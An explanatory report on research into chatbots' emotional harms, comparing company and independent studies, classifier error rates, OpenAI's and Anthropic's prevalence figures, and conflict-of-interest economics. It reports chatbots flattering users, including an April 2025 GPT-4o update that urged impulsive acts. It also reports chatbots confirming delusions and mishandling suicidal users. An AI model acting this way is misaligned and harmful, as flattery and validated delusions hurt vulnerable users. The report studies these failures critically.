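# Company research and independent academic research on the harms of AI chatbots

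## What is being studied, and who can see the evidence

An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. The public uses a deployed product, which combines the model with an interface, safeguards against dangerous answers, and usually some memory of earlier chats. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than one billion people use the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, each week.

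People use chatbots mostly to get facts, advice on a task or help with writing, but some also talk to them about loneliness, their love lives or thoughts of suicide. Researchers at universities and inside the companies now study the emotional and social effects of chatbots, meaning changes in users' mood, loneliness, beliefs, dependence or relationships that have some link to chatbot use. Their access to evidence is very unequal. The companies hold the records of conversations, and they decide what to measure and what to publish.

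### Effects that take weeks to appear

Chatbots could increase or reduce loneliness, even among people who use them only for work. A chatbot that saves an hour of work frees an hour that could be spent with friends, but it may also replace a conversation with the colleague or parent whom the user would otherwise have asked. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe both possibilities in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*.

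Emotional reliance is an attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace other people, obligations or wellbeing. OpenAI labels conversations using a very similar definition, given in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It is doubtful whether the word "addiction" fits. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but found no adequate proof of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

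Delusions are rarer and more alarming. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes 17 reported cases examined by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues. Some people believed they had received a revelation about the nature of reality, some believed the chatbot was sentient or divine, and some had formed a romantic bond with it. Morrin puts much of the blame on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter users, which can turn a conversation into an echo chamber for one person. The press calls these delusions "AI psychosis", but the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out that this is not a medical diagnosis.

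Another concern is how chatbots reply to suicidal users. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports outside tests in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer the user to help. All these concerns apply to teenagers, who are still learning how to get on with other people. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for teenagers in August 2026 and called it an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

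An episode from April 2025 partly explains why companies did not find all this before release. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what happened. The company's tests before launch generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who got the new version liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy, and a test of whether users like a chatbot is unlikely to show that it is too eager to please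 them.

The other part of the answer is that harm can develop over many messages or chats. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that safeguards can weaken in long exchanges: ChatGPT may offer a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answthat the safeguards should have stopped. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that warning signs can also be spread across separate chats, each harmless when read alone. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), lists compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that build up over days or weeks while every reply looks acceptable.

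### Who controls the research

Four arrangements are common, and they differ in who controls the question, the data, the analysis and the decision to publish.

In internal research, the company controls the design, data and authorship, as with OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress. In a joint study, company staff and outside academics share design, data or authorship. OpenAI describes one such study in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a post it wrote with the MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

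Company-funded research is outside work that the company pays for, with or without giving access to its data. In September 2026, OpenAI opened a $5 million programme to fund studies of how AI shapes the lives of 13- to 17-year-olds. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a critical blog post, highlights one of the programme's scoring criteria, "independence and credibility", which requires applicants to show that they can produce trustworthy findings whether or not these favour AI companies. In independent research, the company controls none of the four things. Zhao and colleagues, for example, recruited ChatGPT users themselves, gathered their own data and blocked access to the chatbots with their own software.

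| Arrangement | Question | Data | Analysis | Publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research | Company | Company | Company | Company | OpenAI's estimates of distress among users |
| Joint study | Shared | Shared, though the company holds the usage data | Shared | Shared | OpenAI with the MIT Media Lab |
| Company-funded research | Outside researchers, on a theme the funder sets | Outside researchers, unless the company grants access to its own | Outside researchers | Outside researchers, within the terms of the grant | OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers (SmarterArticles) |
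| Independent research | Outside researchers | Outside researchers | Outside researchers | Outside researchers | The trial by Zhao and colleagues |

Some projects do not fit neatly into one row of the table. In spring 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, let three outside institutions study questions of their own choosing, using about 250,000 conversations each. The institutions are allowed to publish results that embarrass the company. But Anthropic kept the conversations, labelled them with its own tool, and retained the right to review drafts for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. This arrangement is closest to a joint study, though the institutions had more freedom than that term suggests.

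The labels "company" and "independent" describe who controls the research, not how good it is. An independent survey may have a poor sample, and a company's internal count may use better data than any academic has.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Usage data are a company's records of how people use its product, including chat logs, account details and safety flags. They are especially useful for measuring prevalence, the share of users or conversations in which something occurs in a given period. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) argued that policymakers need such figures to decide which harms to prioritize with their limited resources. Companies get these figures from millions of conversations by using a classifier, a tool that automatically labels each one. When an event is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more conversations wrongly than correctly.

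The prevalence of a problem among chatbot users does not show whether the chatbot caused it. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that around 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of those people may have got worse through talking to the chatbot, others were already suicidal and mentioned it there, and a few may be alive because of its reply. Researchers cannot distinguish these groups from the percentage alone. To determine the chatbot's effect, they have to know what would have happened without it.

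Surveys can reach people whose chatbot logs nobody outside the company can read, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, found that 2.7% of pupils in their English sample had used AI for mental health support in the past year. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, reported a figure of 19.2% for Americans aged 12 to 21. Much of this sevenfold difference probably comes from the questions. The English pupils saw AI in a long list of places to find support, which Okechukwu and colleagues think may have lowered their estimate. The Americans were asked whether they had ever sought advice from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. They were also older on average,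 and they answered at least six months later, in November 2025.

Surveys that compare heavy users with light users are also hard to interpret, because loneliness or anxiety may lead people to use chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that assessed 3,843 adolescents at two points in time. Earlier anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but earlier dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. This is one study and needs repeating, but it counts against reading every correlation as harm caused by the product. Most of the field's evidence is correlational. Of the 36 articles on dependence in the review, 19 were surveys that compared measures taken at a single point in time, and one was an experiment.

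A randomised controlled trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. Zhao and colleagues had 306 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the other, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far people's scores spread), and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or on wellbeing more broadly. The effect on loneliness is small but real enough to take seriously. It was also measured only in people who had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and those most attached to a chatbot may well have refused.

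*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games, with no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. This result and the seemingly contrary one from the other trial can both be right, because giving someone a new companion is a different experiment from taking away an assistant they already rely on. Neither trial was large enough to reveal much about the most serious harms, since an event that affects one user in a thousand would occur, on average, less than once among 625 people.

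Researchers depend on case reports for those events, in which clinicians describe single patients in detail. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concludes that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause, which counting conversations could not have shown. A case report can establish that something happens and suggest how, but it cannot give a rate and has no comparison group. The evidence on delusions hardly goes beyond case reports. Diel and colleagues found seven articles on the subject, six of them purely conceptual.

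The last kind of evidence comes from testing the model without real users. A tester, a script or another AI model writes messages as a distressed person might, and experts or a further model grade the replies. These tests are cheap and repeatable, and anyone with access to the model can run them. They measure what the chatbot writes but not how a reader responds, and a reader may ignore it. Diel and colleagues point out that the tests also tend to begin with an empty chat, whereas real users have accounts, histories and personal settings that alter the replies. Morrin and colleagues add that many longer tests stop at five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges.

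### What the company holds

A company can follow one account through months of chats, but outsiders almost never can. Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, lists this ability among the things researchers most want, along with knowing when a chatbot's memory feature shaped a reply. The group is not neutral, since it advised the lawyers for the family of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. But the case supports its point about evidence, because the public knows how those conversations developed through the family's own search and the lawsuit that followed.

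The company also knows which version of the model answered. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, all under the same name. An academic who surveyed ChatGPT users in the last week of April 2025 would have mixed people who were using the sycophantic version with people who were not, and would have had little way to tell them apart.

Companies also keep their safety flags internal. OpenAI's classifiers flag and block some replies, its staff review conversations that suggest a threat to others, and since 2026 its systems have written short notes on earlier signs of danger for use in later chats. Companies keep the results of product experiments internal too. These results may matter most for questions of cause, because every A/B test is a randomised trial, often on more people than a university could afford to recruit. The company running the test chooses what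 to measure, and in April 2025 OpenAI measured user approval.

Outsiders see only a selection of the evidence. In 2024 CDT found that many companies let researchers probe their products for dangerous answers but offered no information on how people used them. Companies have published more since then, but Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that "There is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a collection of 24,521 conversations with 52 models that 5,000 people agreed to share. The collection is useful, but it averages about five conversations per person and three or four exchanges per conversation, so it would not show a slow change over several months. People who share their chats may also differ from those who keep them private.

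### What a chat log leaves out

Even a complete log records only the conversation, so a company does not normally learn whether a user slept that night, stopped taking medication or went into hospital. Morrin and colleagues, several of them clinicians, warn that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. A calm person and a person in crisis may type much the same thing, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least.

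Clinicians and families see some of the evidence. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with psychosis who improved little after six weeks of treatment. His parents noticed that he was growing secretive and spending evenings alone with a chatbot. But families and doctors often don't know about such conversations. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but told no one else, including her therapist. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it. In a small student survey, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 35 of the 42 users who were or had been in treatment had kept their chatbot use from their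 therapist.

AI companies hold the chat logs and clinics hold the health records, so hardly anyone can study them together. That would require the patient's consent and a secure link between the two, which Morrin and colleagues propose.

This division of the evidence raises three questions. Can a company credibly assess its own product when it alone holds most of the data and stands to lose from bad findings? What does outside research add if academics must work largely without that data? And how could outsiders get access to the data and the models without exposing users' private conversations?

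## How companies measure harm in their own chatbots

A company that measures how often its chatbot harms people has to decide what counts as harm, look for it in an enormous number of conversations, check whether a new model does better, and then choose how much of this to publish. OpenAI lists five steps in its procedure: define the problem, begin to measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, change the model or the product, and measure again.

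OpenAI has only recently begun measuring how its chatbot harms users. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, its investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place, even though some affected users for weeks or months.

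### Deciding what to count

OpenAI starts by writing guides, which it calls taxonomies. Each one describes the signs of one kind of conversation and what good and bad replies look like. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the guides it used in October 2025. They wrote ideal replies, rated the replies of different models and commented on the company's approach.

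OpenAI's guide on severe mental health symptoms covers signs of psychosis and mania, and milder signals such as an isolated delusion. The company began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common psychiatric emergencies with intense symptoms. It did not write a separate guide for depression because its work on suicide already covered the most acute form. The guide on suicide and self-harm covers both open statements and indirect signs. The guide on emotional reliance is meant to distinguish it from healthy use of the chatbot.

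These choices determine part of the result in advance. Someone whose moderate depression slowly worsens over a year of chats may fit none of the three descriptions. A user who has stopped seeing friends but never mentions it to ChatGPT will probably not be counted under emotional reliance.

### How small errors distort a count

A classifier then applies the definitions to real conversations, and it can miss true cases or flag false ones. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Specificity is very important for rare events, because non-cases are so numerous that even a small error rate among them can produce more false flags than true ones.

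Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that a company's classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Among a million users there are 700 true cases, and the classifier catches 630 of them. It also wrongly flags about 999 of the other 999,300 users, or 0.1%. That makes 1,629 flagged users, or 0.16%, and only about 39% of the flags are correct. Despite the classifier's high sensitivity and specificity, a company that published the raw count would report more than twice the true figure.

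If specificity rises to 99.99%, the false alarms drop to about 100 and roughly 86% of the flags are right. If it falls to 99%, there are nearly 10,000 false alarms and only 6% of the flags are right.

Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards from the share of users flagged to the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Without the error rates, a published figure could correspond to quite different true shares of users. Suppose a company reports flagging 0.07% of its users. If its method catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of other users, the true share is about 0.02%. If it catches only 50% of true cases but wrongly flags no one, the true share is 0.14%, about six times as high.

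OpenAI explains that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false alarms, and compares the problem to testing for rare diseases. But it did not publish either error rate with its October 2025 estimates or explain whether it had corrected those estimates for false alarms.

False flags accumulate when a company counts users instead of messages. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, a person who sends 100 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of at least one false flag that week, which is more than the 0.07% in the example. Heavy users would therefore look more troubled than light users even if they were not, unless the company checked the flags or required more than one.

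### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for all three areas as percentages, without numbers of people. Platformer calculated those numbers in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, using a base of 800 million weekly users.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI counted among users | Possible signs of a mental health emergency | Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | Signs of potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT |
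| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Number of people (Platformer) | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some users more than once. The two figures on suicide also measure different things. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

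OpenAI's figures also do not estimate how many ChatGPT users are suicidal, because most people with suicidal thoughts presumably do not type them into ChatGPT in any particular week. Platformer cites a survey in which 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 reported serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is more than eighty times OpenAI's figure, but the survey covered a whole year, a younger group and a much broader question.

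OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved and that later ones might not be comparable. Such changes would make it hard to tell from the estimates whether things are getting better. If the figure for psychosis fell to 0.05% next year, the cause could be a better chatbot, a different mix of users or a stricter classifier. Even so, these are probably the best figures anyone has for how many people bring such problems to a chatbot. They show that the number is in the hundreds of thousands or more, unless the classifier was much worse than OpenAI believed.

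### What Anthropic found in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's published research on how people use Claude relies heavily on Clio, a tool the company described in 2024 that lets staff study conversations without reading them. A Claude model first extracts the main features of each conversation, such as its topic. Clio then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a short description of each group that leaves out private details. Clio drops groups with too few people, since describing a very small group could identify someone. Analysts see the descriptions and the counts.

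This protects users better than having staff read chats, but makes mistakes harder to spot. If the model takes a dark joke for a confession, or the reverse, an analyst who sees only a summary of several hundred conversations is unlikely to notice.

*How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship*, a 2025 Anthropic study, used Clio to analyze about 4.5 million conversations from free and paid accounts. In 131,484 of them, or 2.9%, people wanted emotional support, personal advice or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Claude resisted the user's requests in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, mostly for safety reasons, and users tended to sound slightly more positive at the end than at the beginning.

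The last finding is weak evidence that the conversations helped. Anthropic measured the wording of messages, not how people felt the next day, and people also sound more cheerful after a chatbot flatters them. The low share of companionship may be accurate for Claude, which many people use for work, but readers can infer little from it about products that companies sell as companions.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", which broadly means the potential to distort a user's view of reality or lead them to hand over judgements and choices they ought to make themselves. The research team included Anthropic staff. In some conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them or that they had a grand identity. In others, it passed firm moral judgement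 on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

In Anthropic's study, severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's percentages to show which chatbot is safer, because OpenAI counted people over a week, Anthropic counted conversations, and the two companies were looking for different things. Anthropic's cases are also only potential harms, since the researchers judged what an exchange might do to someone and did not follow that person afterwards.

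Two of the findings are awkward for Anthropic, which is some reason to take them seriously. Disempowerment potential became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it. The rise could come from the models, from new kinds of users, or from people trusting Claude with more personal matters. The ratings are easier to interpret. People often like replies that may be bad for them when they rate them.

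### Testing new models on difficult cases

Prevalence figures describe a chatbot's users. To find out whether a new model responds better to them, companies mostly test it before release on difficult conversations they have collected or written. Companies would be slow to find faults in rare replies if they relied on live conversations alone.

OpenAI's October 2025 results come from three different kinds of comparison:

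| Measure | Compared with | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in live use | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies on difficult cases, as judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | 39% (677 replies) | 52% (630 replies) | 42% (507 replies) |
| Score on difficult cases, as judged by an AI model | GPT-5 of August 2025 | From 27% to 92% | From 77% to 91% | From 50% to 97% |

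The estimates for live use matter most, but they are the hardest to interpret because OpenAI reported the percentage fall but not the starting rate. A 65% fall could mean that bad replies went from 20% to 7% of these conversations, or from 2% to 0.7%. The difference is very large in absolute terms because OpenAI has a million or more suicidal users a week.

OpenAI's choice of test cases partly explains the large gains in its automated scores. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to its report on the model's safety testing, says that the company chose cases that its existing models handled poorly. The August model's 27% is therefore a score on difficult cases and does not mean that the model failed 73% of distressed users. Almost any change would also have looked like progress, because a test made of one model's failures is bound to be harder for that model than for its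 successor. Scores on the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance rose by 65 and 47 percentage points, while scores on two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had rose by only 6 and 9 points, though from a higher start.

OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and to measure its progress. That is a sensible way to teach the model, but it means a high score mainly shows that the model has learned OpenAI's idea of a good reply.

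The clinicians provide a partial check, and they found a smaller improvement, though against a different model. Pairs of clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. This may be worse than it sounds, because two clinicians would agree 50% of the time if each approved half the replies at random, and 68% of the time if each approved 80% at random.

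Some of this disagreement reflects a lack of knowledge about what helps. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good reply, ChatGPT responds to a user who prefers talking to AI over talking to people. It encourages the user to value human company but ends by asking what makes conversations with it easier or better. Platformer objected that this invites the user to compliment the chatbot and keep chatting. (The columnist discloses having a partner who works at Anthropic.) The objection seems right, but a reasonable clinician might think the question is a good way to find out why the person avoids other people.

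In 2026, OpenAI added tests for danger that builds up across separate chats. The tests use short notes that its systems now write about earlier warning signs. OpenAI reported that safe replies from ChatGPT's default model at the time improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because an error in a note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

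MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released on 23 September 2026, covers more than emergencies. It is an open benchmark, a standard test that anyone can run, and more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. OpenAI argued that most earlier tests had concentrated on crises and judged every reply by the same broad criteria. People also ask chatbots about a difficult relationship, everyday stress or how to support a friend, and a reply to such questions can be bad without being dangerous.

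DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese news brief, reports that OpenAI's MentalHealthBench has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, and that clinicians from 22 countries wrote 5,262 weighted criteria for grading them, just over four per conversation. Separate criteria for each conversation should make the grading less vague, and synthetic conversations let OpenAI share the test without exposing anyone's chats. But the test only covers people as experts and models imagine them. Once a benchmark is public, developers can also train their models to do well on it.

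Outside research gives some support to the claim that models have improved. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models from several companies and published the results in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied data that made the simulations more realistic. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Even so, the improvement is too large to attribute to OpenAI's choice of test questions, though the worst of the newer models, at 36%, still had a serious problem.

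### How GPT-4o passed its tests in April 2025

Good measurements help only if they influence a company's decision to release a model. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o went through every check OpenAI then had, and OpenAI later explained how that happened.

The problem began in training, where a model writes replies to prompts and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed its use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

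Before launch, the update had done well on the standard tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with users who wanted help to do damage, although OpenAI also checked replies about suicide and health. The A/B test also favoured the update. It measured thumbs-up ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and how they used the product.

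The expert testers' doubts came from what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff spend time talking to the model. Some were more worried about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, though staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI also had research projects on emotional reliance and on mirroring, where a model reflects the user's views and manner, but it did not yet use them in launch decisions.

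OpenAI trusted the numbers over the testers' unease and began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, finishing the next day. Staff watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. This removed much of the worst behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

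Testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. OpenAI's more serious mistake was to train the model partly on users' approval and then rely on the same approval to test it. Sharma and colleagues' later finding about ratings on Claude suggests that the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

OpenAI promised that it could now block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates, since it had not announced this one in advance. By October it had also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety testing for new models.

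### The people who read the chats

AI models do most of the reading. OpenAI uses them to review millions of conversations in several languages, explain what went wrong, quote the evidence and assess the effect on the user. The models pick up complaints, subtle changes of tone, and sometimes faults that users do not seem to have noticed.

When someone appears to be planning to hurt another person, OpenAI sends the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

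Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. Part of their job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and stop it from presenting itself as human. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company admits that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

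Human readers could not replace the classifiers. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Reading one conversation from each of them would take 2,400 reviewers, each reading 100 conversations a day, five days a week. But people still need to check a sample of the flagged conversations to learn how often the classifiers are wrong. According to the available reporting, OpenAI has far more people improving ChatGPT's replies than following up on its most disturbing conversations.

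### What reaches the public

OpenAI's October 2025 post includes definitions, three sets of test results and the clinicians' disagreement, but omits classifier error rates and the starting rates of bad replies in live use. The results can be correct without these rates, but readers need them to work out how many people received a bad reply, which is probably what the public would most like to know.

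Companies would not always have to hand over private conversations to publish more. A short table would be enough for OpenAI to report sensitivity, specificity and the number of flags that clinicians checked. Definitions, benchmarks and grading criteria are also fairly easy to share, and OpenAI has shared some through MentalHealthBench.

### What a company can do that outsiders cannot

Despite these weaknesses, internal research has advantages that a university would find very hard to match, most obviously scale. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, a researcher would need data on roughly 143,000 users to expect 100 cases. Chats from 5,000 volunteers would include about three or four, if people with these symptoms were as likely to volunteer as anyone else.

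Companies can also study the product people are using now. Transluce had to test GPT-4o and other older models through the developer interface, because their makers had already removed them from the consumer apps. A company can test a model before launch, monitor it on the first day and keep the records after replacing it.

Companies can also work quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI took a weekend to recognise a fault that its tests had missed, whereas an academic team would normally still have been recruiting participants at that point.

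Companies' ability to run experiments may be even more valuable. For example, a company could remind a random half of its users to take a break, then compare how late at night the two groups were still chatting. With millions of users, it could detect effects far too small for a university trial to find.

Finally, a company can fix the problems it finds, as OpenAI did when it changed ChatGPT's instructions for everyone on a Sunday night. OpenAI does not always act so promptly. After the joint study with MIT reported troubling results for heavy users in March 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI proposed suggesting breaks to people during very long sessions. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a copy of the article that Khaleej Times carried, reports that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and that the researchers were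 unsure how hard to press the product team. The idea lapsed for months, and OpenAI introduced break reminders only after reports of how severely some users had been affected.

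## Whether a company's findings about itself can be believed

A company that discovers its chatbot is making people lonelier may lose users, face lawsuits and have to change a product that earns it money. If it finds no harm, it can carry on as before. This conflict of interest is a reason to discount a company's favorable findings about itself, though it does not show that any particular finding is false. Companies probably rarely fabricate findings, since too many employees would know. A more likely problem is that many small decisions, each defensible, give the public a better impression of the product than the company's own researchers have.

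### How a conflict of interest affects research

The bias can begin with the choice of question. If a company finds that its chatbot refers too few suicidal users to a crisis line, it can fix the problem cheaply. But if it finds that heavy users would be happier spending half as long with the chatbot, acting on that finding could cost it a good part of its business. The second study may never happen, even if nobody forbids it, simply because no manager asks for it.

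Companies also choose which outcomes to measure. Anthropic judged how Claude affected people's mood from the wording of their messages, and OpenAI judged its April 2025 update partly by users' approval. Both measures were easy to collect and likely to make the product look good. Measuring users' sleep or friendships a month later would have been more informative but slow and expensive, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company avoided it out of self-interest or for convenience.

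Managers, lawyers and press officers may all have a say in whether a company publishes its results. They can ask for another analysis, a softer title or a later publication date, so they seldom need to ban a paper. A year's delay can be as effective as a ban, because by then the company has usually replaced the model the paper studied.

Company researchers who insist on publishing a result that embarrasses their employer also risk losing a promotion and perhaps their job. If they leave, they lose access to the data and cannot finish the work elsewhere. Those who object most to this pressure are probably the first to leave, so the team may gradually be left mostly with people who are comfortable with the company's choices, even if the company fires no one.

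Lawsuits also give company lawyers a good reason to want fewer or vaguer research memos about harm. In an American lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery, so a researcher's memo about harm to teenagers may end up in front of a jury.

### Why silence does not give a company away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that companies cannot hide bad news for long. Suppose ten companies have tested their products and know their true safety scores, which run from 1 to 10 with no ties. The public knows that the tests took place but has not seen the results. If all ten companies stay silent, the public can only assume the average score, 5.5, for each of them. The company with a 10 therefore gains by publishing. Once it does, the average among the silent companies falls to 5, and the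 company with a 9 gains by publishing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down the list until only the company with a 1 is silent and everyone can work out its score.

Companies can be expected to publish even their bad results only if they can't publish false scores, publishing costs little, and the public is suspicious enough to think the worst of silence. The public must also know that a result exists, which is rarely true of research inside AI companies. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can hide bad results when the public doesn't know whether they have any. Outsiders can't tell a silent company with a bad result from one that never ran a test, so they think only slightly worse of either.

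### One study or the best of five

A company that publishes only some of its results can mislead people even if every published study is sound. Suppose that, before any research, there is a 50% chance that a chatbot harms its users. A study will find no harm 80% of the time if the chatbot is harmless and 20% of the time if it is harmful.

The company runs one study, which it has promised to publish whatever the result, and finds no harm. Out of 100 chatbots like this one, 50 would be harmless, and such a study would find no harm in 40 of them. It would also find no harm in 10 of the 50 harmful ones. Of the 50 chatbots with this result, 10 are harmful, so the chance that this chatbot is harmful is now 20%.

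Now suppose that the company runs five separate studies and publishes a single favourable one. A harmless chatbot is almost certain to produce at least one favourable result. But a harmful one will also do so about 67% of the time, since the chance that all five studies detect the harm is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 33%. The chance that the chatbot is harmful is therefore:

0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 1.00) ≈ 40%

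| What the company does | Chance that the chatbot is harmful |
|---|---|
| No study yet | 50% |
| Runs one study, committed to publishing it, and finds no harm | 20% |
| Runs five studies and publishes only a favourable one | About 40% |
| Runs five studies and publishes all of them, and only one finds no harm | About 98% |
| Runs five studies and publishes all of them, and none finds harm | About 0.1% |

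A reader could check every line of the published study and find no errors. But a reader who doesn't know about the other four studies will put the chance of harm at 20%, when it should be 40%, or 98% if the other four all found harm.

Under the same assumptions, a company's silence is weak evidence of harm when outsiders doubt that it ran a study. If everyone knows that the company ran one study and would have published good news, its silence raises the chance of harm to 80%, but if outsiders think there is only a one in ten chance that it ran a study, the chance of harm rises to just 52%.

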